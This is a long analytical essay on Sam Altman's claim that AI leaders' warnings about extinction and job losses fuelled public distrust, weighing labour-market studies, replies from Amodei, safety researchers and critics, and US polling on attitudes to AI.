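Altman thought the industry had been too ambitious on timelines because people are slow to change their behaviour. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quotes him as saying that such change is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". His example was the customers who stuck with Blockbuster.

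Altman gave another explanation besides inertia, which was that AI had not yet had its "iPhone moment". He said all the technical pieces exist, as they did for smartphones in about 2003, but nobody has designed the product that changes how people use them. He called this "mostly a product failure", which puts the blame on companies like his. Jez Corden of Windows Central suggested that "it's not inertia", because AI tools make too many mistakes to be of much use in his work.

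How long AI's effect on jobs is delayed depends on the cause. If the cause is habit, the delay will end gradually, as old contracts expire and new firms start without the old habits. If it is a missing product, a single release could supply it, and the gentle transition that Altman is grateful for could then speed up with little notice. If it is unreliability, the delay will last until the models become reliable, which might take one more generation of models or several.

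### Does inertia refute the forecast?

Blockbuster is an odd example for calming people about their jobs, because the company went bankrupt in 2010, some twelve years after Netflix began renting DVDs by post. Someone who predicted in 1998 that Blockbuster would be gone within two years would have had the date wrong, but the jobs there did eventually disappear.

The inertia argument is about timing, which is part of what Amodei predicted. His shortest period, one year, ended in May 2026, and Lichtenberg reports that US unemployment was 4.2% the following month, so that version of the prediction failed. The five-year version runs until May 2030 and could also fail because of inertia. But job losses that came later, in 2033 for example, would still hurt the people who lost work.

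Losing jobs slowly changes who gets hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of an office's junior staff leave every year for ordinary reasons and the employer stops replacing them. After three years about half the jobs have gone (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) without anyone being fired, and the people hurt are those who would have applied. Some employers are cutting jobs this way. Gartner (2026), a research firm, found that 63% of customer service managers were reducing frontline staff gradually as people left.

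Anyone who thinks Amodei's forecast is wrong, and not just early, has to explain why employers would still want the workers after fully adopting AI. Altman's "human part" is one reason, and the Jevons paradox, which Amodei himself used in May 2026, is another. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century English economist, noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because each unit of work became cheaper and they found more uses for it. Cheaper legal advice might likewise lead people to buy so much more of it that law firms keep all their juniors.

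Amodei said that automating 90% of a job makes the person about ten times as productive. Employment then holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, which would be an extraordinary increase, half the jobs still disappear. The paradox is more comforting for smaller gains, because a worker who becomes 20% more productive keeps the job if demand grows by 20%. It also takes time because, as Lichtenberg notes, customers and workers have to adjust, and Amodei believes AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind. Inertia helps workers by giving demand a chance to catch up.

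### The economy as a whole

So far there is no sign of mass unemployment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, examined the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, over the 33 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most open to automation should have been losing workers. Brookings, which published a summary, reports that the researchers found broad stability instead. The lab later extended the work to March 2026 and still found no meaningful change in the mix, or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*. ("Exposed" in these studies means that AI can do many of the tasks in a job. It doesn't mean that an employer is using AI for them.)

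Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, which put him at odds with his chief executive. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks than among workers in less exposed jobs. He also noted that the US Labor Department lists no occupation in which Claude handles every task. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year.

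This is good evidence against half of all jobs vanishing in a year, but weaker evidence about entry-level work. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't raise any occupation's unemployment rate. Beginners are also a small part of the workforce. If, hypothetically, young people in exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers, losing a fifth of those jobs would lower total employment by only 0.4%. McCrory himself reported that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year.

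### Young workers

The best-known study of this group is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed millions of workers through June 2026 using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Like the Yale researchers, the team found no widespread displacement. But it found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, the same month Altman said he was more worried about the 62-year-old.

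The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many young people lost jobs. If exposed and less exposed occupations each employed 100 young people at the start, the gap would be 19% if the exposed group fell to 81 while the other stayed at 100. It would also be 19% if the exposed group stayed at 100 while the other grew to about 123. A young person would now have a better chance in the less exposed occupations in both cases, but employment would have fallen only in the first.

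*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, up to September 2026. It compares the change in young people's employment in highly exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. The result was −0.127, or a relative shortfall of roughly 12% if the figure is in logarithms, as is usual in such work. The number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed, and the shortfall came mostly from other groups doing better.

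It is not clear whether AI caused these gaps. Brynjolfsson's team tried to rule out other economic shocks in the first version of their paper, but critics immediately objected (Fortune, 2026). Comparing young and older workers in the same occupation helps, since a collapse in demand for programmers, for example, should hurt both. But in an ordinary slump, employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss experienced staff, which would also hurt young workers first. A 2025 study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger offers more direct evidence from inside firms. It found that companies that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, though these companies may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

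Even on the worst reading, a 19% shortfall among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is much smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The shortfall has grown, which is the direction Amodei predicted, and the period his prediction covers has more than three years left.

### The missing office jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, covers white-collar workers of all ages. It compares actual employment with what it would have been if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy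 has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

That fits the sequence Amodei and others described to Axios in 2025, in which employers first stop opening new positions, then stop filling old ones, and only then replace the people they have. It fits other causes just as well, and the researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a huge burst of hiring during the pandemic. Those causes better explain the early part of the decline, because April 2023 was one month after GPT-4 came out, and if Altman is right about inertia, hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around the model by then. Even without AI, white-collar employment might not have followed its old path.

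The report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share had hardly moved. Interest rates alone wouldn't obviously explain the difference, but the drop is small.

### Call centres

Altman once said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*), so call centres are a fair test of his forecasts. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Its report, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, compares headcount at the end of each quarter with a year earlier and finds a fall in only eight of 70 readings since 2009. Those were the latest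 eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

Revelio Labs says only that the decline "coincided with" the rise of chatbots, but one of its comparisons offers evidence beyond timing. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT came out, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while the other white-collar jobs kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't fully explain the decline. The decline began in high-income countries, and some of it may still be due to other cost-cutting. The operator TP, for instance, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with ordinary cost reduction.

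The Philippines seems to contradict this. Fortune reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, used industry figures to show that call-centre employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. Both sets of figures can be right, because a company may close a call centre in Ohio, give some of the work to a chatbot and send the rest to Manila. Call-centre employment would then fall worldwide while rising in the Philippines. Slok also pointed to falling unemployment in India and the Philippines, but national rates depend on so many other things that they are weak evidence about one industry.

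In the middle-income countries, half of the workers who leave call centres for another job move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product) or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Because these workers have mostly found other work, an unemployment rate would not show what happened to them. A 5.3% fall is far from "totally gone", but it has already left many of the people affected in worse jobs.

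### When employers act on the forecast

Company announcements are the least reliable evidence of AI's effect on jobs. According to Rogelberg, tech companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs in 2026 by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those that cited AI. Altman says some companies are "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He has an interest in saying so, but the suspicion is sensible, because a chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather blame AI than admit the mistake.

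An employer may also cut hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty, since firms can change their plans before they install any AI, while the effects of actual use may take much longer to appear. Moneywise reports that in a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99% of 825 senior executives expected AI to reduce their headcount at least somewhat within two years.

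If some junior jobs are missing because employers expect AI to do the work, the warnings may have reduced hiring as well as frightened the public. An executive who hears them and believes that AI will soon do the work of a first-year analyst has a reason not to hire one this year. Nobody has measured how much of the shortfall comes from such expectations. OpenAI's frequent sales talk about what AI can do would have the same effect.

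## Replies from AI safety researchers and other critics

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that it was wrong to call the problem a messaging issue because the details are "scary on their merits". He also hoped somebody had asked Altman for his own odds of catastrophe. Nikola Jurkovic, another AI safety researcher, argued that the industry has a communications problem because the stakes really are that high.

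Both disagreed with Altman about why AI seems scary, though neither was praising the way the industry talks. If an accurate account of advanced AI frightens people, better wording can calm them only by leaving something out.

### Scary on the merits

Altman can't easily reject this, because he told Senra that he too worried about loss of control. His best answer is that people can give a true warning badly. A doctor who tells a patient she has a one-in-four chance of dying, without mentioning that there is an operation, has told the truth but left her more frightened than she needs to be, with no idea what to do next. Altman made a similar complaint when he said that the field had not explained the benefits or "how the downsides can be mitigated".

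That answer works only if there is a solution to describe. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed his account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). If Hubinger is also right that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, an honest speaker can describe precautions but not a solution.

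When the podcast came out, an open letter had already asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, including, Lichtenberg notes, Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's own chief scientist. Like the builder in Altman's impression, they were still building AI, but they were asking for help to slow everyone down together, which is the obvious remedy for a race. Altman's impression included the warning but left out this remedy.

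Adler's question about the odds matters because the answer would clarify Altman's complaint. If Altman thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, then he would consider a 25% estimate 250 times too high, and his real disagreement is with the forecast. If he thinks it is 5%, he agrees that the danger is enormous, and the more hopeful account he wants would have to mention a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. Few people would find that account reassuring, even if it also discussed small businesses. His later rejection of a 10% risk is compatible with both numbers.

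Some of Altman's critics don't accept that the warnings are true. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him in 2023, wrote in *Sam Altman says trust me* (16 September 2026) that he had "zero confidence" that Altman would do the right thing for humanity. He compared leaving safety to the AI companies with leaving it to cigarette makers. But he also attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for suggesting that AI was probably a greater danger than nuclear war. Marcus called the claims about AI "mere speculation" compared with estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war, which rest on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, weapons tests and knowledge of how many warheads exist. He argued that even if people misused AI to cause something as bad as Covid-19, which he says killed 19 to 36 million people, the toll would be about a tenth of that of a nuclear war.

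Marcus is right that nobody can support a p(doom) with evidence of that kind, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to show that the risk is small. His Covid comparison is also about people misusing AI, whereas Hubinger fears a system that nobody can control, and past disasters are little help in estimating how many people such a system would kill. Still, Marcus's objection weakens Adler's reply, because people who distrust Altman equally still disagree about whether AI is scary on the merits.

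### Amodei's post

Amodei had answered a similar charge eight days before the podcast came out. The investor Gavin Baker had said on the All-In podcast and on X that Amodei's warnings had contributed to the American backlash, especially against data centres. Baker thought that someone who would soon run one of the world's most important companies should try to be a more positive advocate for his industry, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

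In his reply, posted on X on Saturday 15 August, Amodei accepted that AI is unpopular and called this a big problem. He denied that his own messaging had been "disproportionately negative", pointing to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about how much good AI could do (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He also complained that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

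Amodei blamed "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the passage in which Amodei wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Amodei didn't think a "glitzy marketing campaign" would win them back, because the promise that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people find deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer", he wrote. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

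Altman and Amodei disagree less than the reporting suggests. Amodei wrote that warnings had not "primarily caused" the public's view of AI, which leaves open the possibility that they did some damage. Altman never said they were the only cause. Both also think the industry has fallen short on AI's benefits. Altman says it has explained them badly, while Amodei says it has not produced enough of them.

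Amodei's defence of his own record is weaker than the rest of the post. He says his writing covers risks and benefits about equally, but the public can still hear mostly about the risks, because "25%" is easier to fit in a headline than a long essay about biology. He can fairly blame the people who cut the clips, but after several years of this he can also guess which sentence they will use.

Altman has had the same trouble getting both the good and the bad reported. In October he told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, which is the sort of message he had asked for, but the headline of Stanciuc's (2026) report, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, mentioned only the harm.

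The explanation about trust is also incomplete, because distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades can't by itself explain why concern about AI has grown since 2021. Amodei could plausibly reply that people began to apply their old suspicion to AI only once they started hearing about it and using it, but the warnings were part of what they heard.

### Would cures bring trust?

An OpenAI employee replied to Amodei that the pharmaceutical industry constantly produces advances yet remains one of the least trusted industries. Constantin reports that she expected people to judge AI companies on much else, including their prices, lobbying and secrecy, how they share the gains, and who ends up with the power.

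Her comparison is a serious problem for Amodei's remedy. People who distrust drug companies still take their medicines, so a useful product can evidently attract customers without earning their trust, and AI companies already have customers. A cure for cancer would be a far greater benefit than anything a chatbot has done, and it might make people grateful to the scientists behind it, but they could still resent the company that owned the patent and set the price.

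Her objection applies to Altman too. If people care about prices, lobbying and who holds power, explaining the benefits better won't win them over any more than producing the benefits would. Her point about power is close to his own concerns, since he wanted the industry to talk about people having more power, but she was talking about how the companies behave.

Yann LeCun, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, the method behind today's AI, also replied to Amodei. He argued that the only way forward was to make AI widely available. This addresses the suspicion that somebody is planning to take advantage of people, because it is harder for a single company to do that when people can get the technology elsewhere. But LeCun runs an AI company himself, and wide availability would not reassure people who worry that a dangerous system might escape control. It could worry them more,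 because more people would have such a system.

Amodei promised in the post to avoid empty promises and to be honest about the risks in the meantime. In a November clip quoted by the blogger Reece (2026) in *Disease relics*, he says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past", and that he thinks this will take less than a decade. In August he had called a smaller version of this promise a cliché. Amodei went on to say that society would trust the company that "gets the risks right". Reece called this the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach he had seen, but doubted it would work. He thought that too much gloom would leave users distrusting every AI company, including Anthropic.

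### Disliking AI for what it does

Jez Corden of Windows Central, who finds AI too unreliable for his own work, thought Altman "just doesn't get it". In his view, the main problem is that most people don't find AI very useful. The day before he wrote this, he asked Microsoft's Copilot for links to some of his old articles, and it made up the links. He suspects that AI's mistakes keep it out of important work, and that businesses where mistakes don't matter much gain too little from AI to care about it.

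Corden has good reason to be annoyed by the made-up links, but his claim about most people is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's billion users. Many of them could be using it for small things or because an employer told them to, but most people who found it useless would have stopped. His argument better explains why some people who have tried AI dislike it, even if they have never heard of p(doom).

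Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, published by Futurism, puts more weight on the effects of AI. He says people are angry because AI makes their lives worse for the benefit of a few powerful companies, and because data centres are nearly impossible to live next to. Citing Wired, he says tech chief executives are increasingly trying to talk their way out of the backlash, and he accuses them of treating trust as something they can win back with "a little razzle-dazzle". That criticism is fair to some of them, but not to Amodei, who had said that marketing would not restore trust.

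Benedict Collins made a similar case in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*. He asked whether people were wrong to suspect that governments and companies were out to screw them over. He argued that the benefits of AI are mostly still promises, while its use in surveillance is already extensive. One of his examples was Flock, a network of number-plate cameras that some police officers have used to stalk former partners. A better explanation of AI wouldn't resolve people's objections to that, and might well strengthen them.

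Altman could accept all of this and still say that the warnings made matters worse. The economist Paul Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* lists fear first among the causes of public dislike, alongside hostility to data centres, resentment of tech oligarchs and "enshittification", companies' habit of making their products worse once people depend on them. But in his opening example, an optimistic message was badly received. Students loudly booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he gave a graduation speech heralding the arrival of AI.

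Lichtenberg's account of the Coxon episode allows a rough test of how much effect warnings have on their own. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's, drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million. A warning that "the world is in peril" from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in two days. Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because hostility to data centres had grown in the meantime and the public was receptive to dire warnings.

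If he is right, the causation partly runs the other way from Altman's version, because people who already disliked the industry became more willing to listen to warnings about it. However, views on X measure only attention, and a post's spread can depend on which large account shared it first. Lichtenberg mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as a false one. A cascade would also fit Altman's complaint, since three years of repetition may have prepared people for Coxon even if each earlier warning seemed to have little effect.

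### Zuckerberg and others who agreed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained about doom earlier that month. He published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August, according to AsiaOne's *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta's ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026). He writes that he is surprised to hear so many AI developers talk in a way that is "so filled with doom", and that he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, would rush to build it.

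Altman raised the same objection in his impression, but he at least gave the builders' reason, which is the fear that somebody worse would build AI first. That reason may be self-serving or mistaken, but it isn't hard to understand.

Zuckerberg responds to the fear by pointing to history. Each time a new technology arrived, he writes, people worried about being left behind, and each time more of them shared in greater prosperity, health and freedom. He expects the same from AI if companies distribute it widely instead of leaving it to a few institutions. Everyone would have a personal agent working day and night and tools for starting a business without raising money or hiring a large team, and free versions would reach billions of people. He also predicts more employment over time.

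The argument from past technologies has some force against the warning about jobs, because earlier machines did eliminate jobs and people did find others, though some workers never found one as good. It is much weaker against the warning about extinction. Humanity has survived every technology so far, but if one had caused extinction, nobody would be here to record it.

Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest. Barmann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Pens Arguably Out of Touch and Self-Serving Manifesto*, read the essay as an argument that Meta's AI would be better for humanity than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. There is little sign that rejecting doom has made the public trust him. In a survey reported by The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), about 70% of young Americans distrusted him over AI, the same share as distrusted Altman and only somewhat fewer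 than distrusted Amodei. Many of them no doubt already distrusted Zuckerberg because of Facebook, so the survey is a poor test of his message. Still, the result is consistent with Amodei's claim that honesty about the risks is "no worse" for public trust than ignoring them.

A journalist offered better support for Altman by drawing on the airline industry. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Amodei makes the whole AI industry sound unsafe by constantly talking about safety. Airlines learned to keep the subject out of their advertising. According to research by the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising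 its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

The comparison explains how a company can frighten customers by mentioning a danger, even when it means to reassure them. But airlines still talk about safety. They moved it into the briefing that every passenger must sit through, and as Gioino says, they have spent years making that briefing entertaining. They could leave crashes out of their advertisements partly because passengers could assume that somebody else was checking the planes. Pan Am's campaign also promised safety, and it looked so bad because of the bomb. An AI company that takes Altman's advice and talks mainly about benefits could look bad in the same way if an accident soon follows.

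Tyler Austin Harper, a writer sceptical of the industry, agreed with Altman that the warnings were bad public relations but had no sympathy for him. In a post that Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, printed just before Altman's remarks, Harper said he doubted the industry's claims partly because its supposed geniuses had branded their product the "Best-Case-Mass-Layoffs-Worst-Case-Extinction Machine" without foreseeing how badly people would react.

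Harper's joke also applies to Altman, who had given both warnings himself, and this is the reply he can least defend himself against. His record doesn't make his claim about the warnings' effect false. Someone who had given them for years and watched them backfire would be a valuable witness, but to be one, Altman would have had to say what he once hoped the warnings would do and when he noticed they were doing something else.

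### Is doom talk a form of advertising?

An older and more cynical explanation of the warnings is that AI companies use them to advertise. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes three versions of this explanation, all of which he considers clearly false. In the first, talk of danger makes the product sound powerful, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to handle a company's paperwork. In the second, it distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the third, which he says is the most popular, the companies hope to convince governments that only a few big firms can be trusted with AI.

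Part of his evidence is that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording covers more than extinction, so the survey doesn't show that half of them see a 10% chance of extinction alone. Others have risked money to give the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

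Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, when he did not work in technology. He cites a New Yorker account of a private meeting at OpenAI in 2017, where Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, presented executives with ways to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money. This is only one man's recollection, but it is useful evidence because the executives had no public audience to impress. If they had thought of the danger as a selling point, Brockman would have had less reason to treat it as a distraction from fundraising.

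This is a convincing case that many of the people giving the warnings mean them, though sincere warnings could also help sell the product. Amodei denied in February 2026 that they do, saying, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest", and calling it "not an effective marketing strategy" (Fortune, 2026). But Gioino notes that Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first has reassured corporate customers that its models are less risky than those of its competitors. A company can hardly have that reputation without reminding people that AI has risks.

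The accusation is more plausible for the warning about jobs. Collins describes a private event where a speaker predicted that superintelligence would eliminate up to half of the world's workforce within ten years, and that the companies best placed to exploit this would gain unimaginable riches and control. The senior managers in the audience applauded. Employers can hear a forecast that threatens workers as an offer to cut the wage bill. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of The Maybe podcast. She argues that when a technology executive says AI will soon do your job, the prediction is really a command. People who believe it buy the product and reorganise their companies around it, which makes the prediction come true.

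Altman's podcast interview with Senra gives little support to the accusation that AI companies use warnings of extinction as advertising. He runs one of the companies that supposedly profit from these warnings, yet he complained publicly that they had put people off. A cynic could reply that the warnings worked as advertising in 2023, when OpenAI was raising money from Microsoft, and that Altman dropped them in 2026 because he was about to sell shares to a public that had turned against AI. His remarks fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if he always believed in the danger and has come to regret how people talk about it.

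Altman's irritation has a simpler commercial explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. When Anthropic says that AI is dangerous and that it is the careful company, it gets most of the benefit, because it attracts customers who want a careful supplier, but the fear spreads to every company that makes AI. Anthropic therefore builds its reputation in a way that also hurts OpenAI, much as an airline that advertised how rarely it crashed would hurt other airlines.

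## What the evidence says about public distrust of AI

Altman claims that people distrust AI partly because the people who build it have warned of extinction and mass unemployment. If he is right, concern should have risen after the best-known warnings. People who read a warning in an experiment should also think worse of AI than people who read something else, and Americans should often mention extinction or jobs when pollsters ask what worries them. If the warnings had little effect, concern should have risen after other events, such as the arrival of chatbots or plans for a data centre nearby.

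The effect of the warning about jobs is harder to test. A graduate who fears that AI will keep her out of work would give a pollster the same answer whether she had heard Amodei's forecast or had sent off sixty job applications and got no reply.

### When concern rose

Few polls include a direct question about distrust. The most useful series comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below are from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

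| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

(The 2021 question had slightly different wording and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs".)

Almost the whole rise took place between December 2022 and early August 2023. Pew started its December interviews less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, before most people had tried it. By the next survey, people had had eight months to use it or read about it. They had also heard many warnings about AI. Altman gave his "lights out" warning in January, and in March an open letter called for a pause. In May, Hinton left Google and spoke about the dangers, and the one-sentence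 statement on extinction appeared at the end of that month. The timing fits Altman's explanation, but it fits equally well if ChatGPT itself unsettled people.

The evidence since 2023 fits Altman's claim less well. The warnings continued, and Amodei's forecast about office jobs came out only a few weeks before Pew's June 2025 survey, yet concern in that survey was one point lower than the year before. A year later it had risen two points, back to its 2023 level.

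Negative opinion of AI could have stayed flat if people were getting used to AI while the warnings kept frightening them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the question changed a little. In *AI W38 Topline* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), 34% of heavy users gave a negative answer about AI, compared with 46% of people who didn't use it. If using AI caused that whole 12-point difference, and everyone who took up chatbots became a heavy user, the 16-point rise in use would have lowered negative opinion by about two points (16% of 12). Familiarity could therefore have hidden a small effect of the warnings since 2024, but probably not a large one.

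Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Opinion improved between 2023 and 2025 while AI's builders kept saying it might kill everyone, so the warnings evidently didn't prevent the improvement, although they may have slowed it. Gallup also asks whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which is closer to a measure of distrust. In 2026, 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some", four points below 2025 but still above 2023, the year of the extinction statement.

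Coxon's resignation from Anthropic offers a further test of whether warnings change public opinion, because his post reached more people than any earlier warning of its kind. About two weeks later, from 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Gottfried and colleagues had found 63% in a Pew survey in February, and YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May. The three polls gave respondents different answer options (16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure"), so comparing them could easily miss a shift of a few points, but it should reveal a large change in public opinion.

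### Young adults and the fear for jobs

Pew's overall figure has been flat since 2023, but opinion has shifted considerably within some age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited fell from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, then rose to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The margins of error are wider for these smaller samples, but Gallup found a similar rise among under-30s, with the share who think AI does more harm than good increasing from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

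The extinction warning is a poor explanation for this pattern. Extinction threatens 55-year-olds as well as 25-year-olds, and although the younger group has more years to lose, that hardly explains why the older group became calmer. The warning about jobs fits better, since Amodei was talking about entry-level work. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%. However, employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI was falling further behind in the same period, so they had a reason to worry even if they hadn't heard Amodei's warning.

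Comparing people by education gives a rough check on where the fear comes from. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that wants stricter rules for AI companies. Among the voters surveyed, 27% were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and 47% were not worried at all. College graduates worried much less than other people. If the public had taken its fears from Amodei, graduates should have worried more, because he was forecasting the loss of the office jobs they do. Many people may have heard only a vague version of his warning, about "jobs" in general, but that doesn't explain why graduates worried less.

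Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks running "24/7" along the interstate (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This is one person's account, but many people in his position could imagine losing their jobs this way without hearing a warning from the head of an AI company.

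Politics also affects who is concerned. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The polls asked different questions, so the gap may have opened more slowly than these figures suggest. But both parties could hear the same warnings from the same executives, so something else must explain why Democrats became the more worried party. The most likely cause is that Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and opposed slowing AI down.

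### What people say worries them

Pollsters offer people different lists of worries, so no single ranking covers everything from jobs to extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas people given a checklist can tick every box.

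Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and extinction did badly, and extinction came last. The team had no obvious reason to want that result, since its members work for campaign groups that want the public to demand regulation, and some are worried about extinction themselves. But the study measured what would make people take actions such as signing a petition, so a message that ranked low could still make readers uneasy.

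Answers about single worries, taken from separate surveys, look like this:

| Worry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and politics | 77% worry that people could use AI to stir up political chaos (Reuters/Ipsos, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues) |
| Jobs | 79% expect AI to reduce US jobs within ten years (Gallup) |
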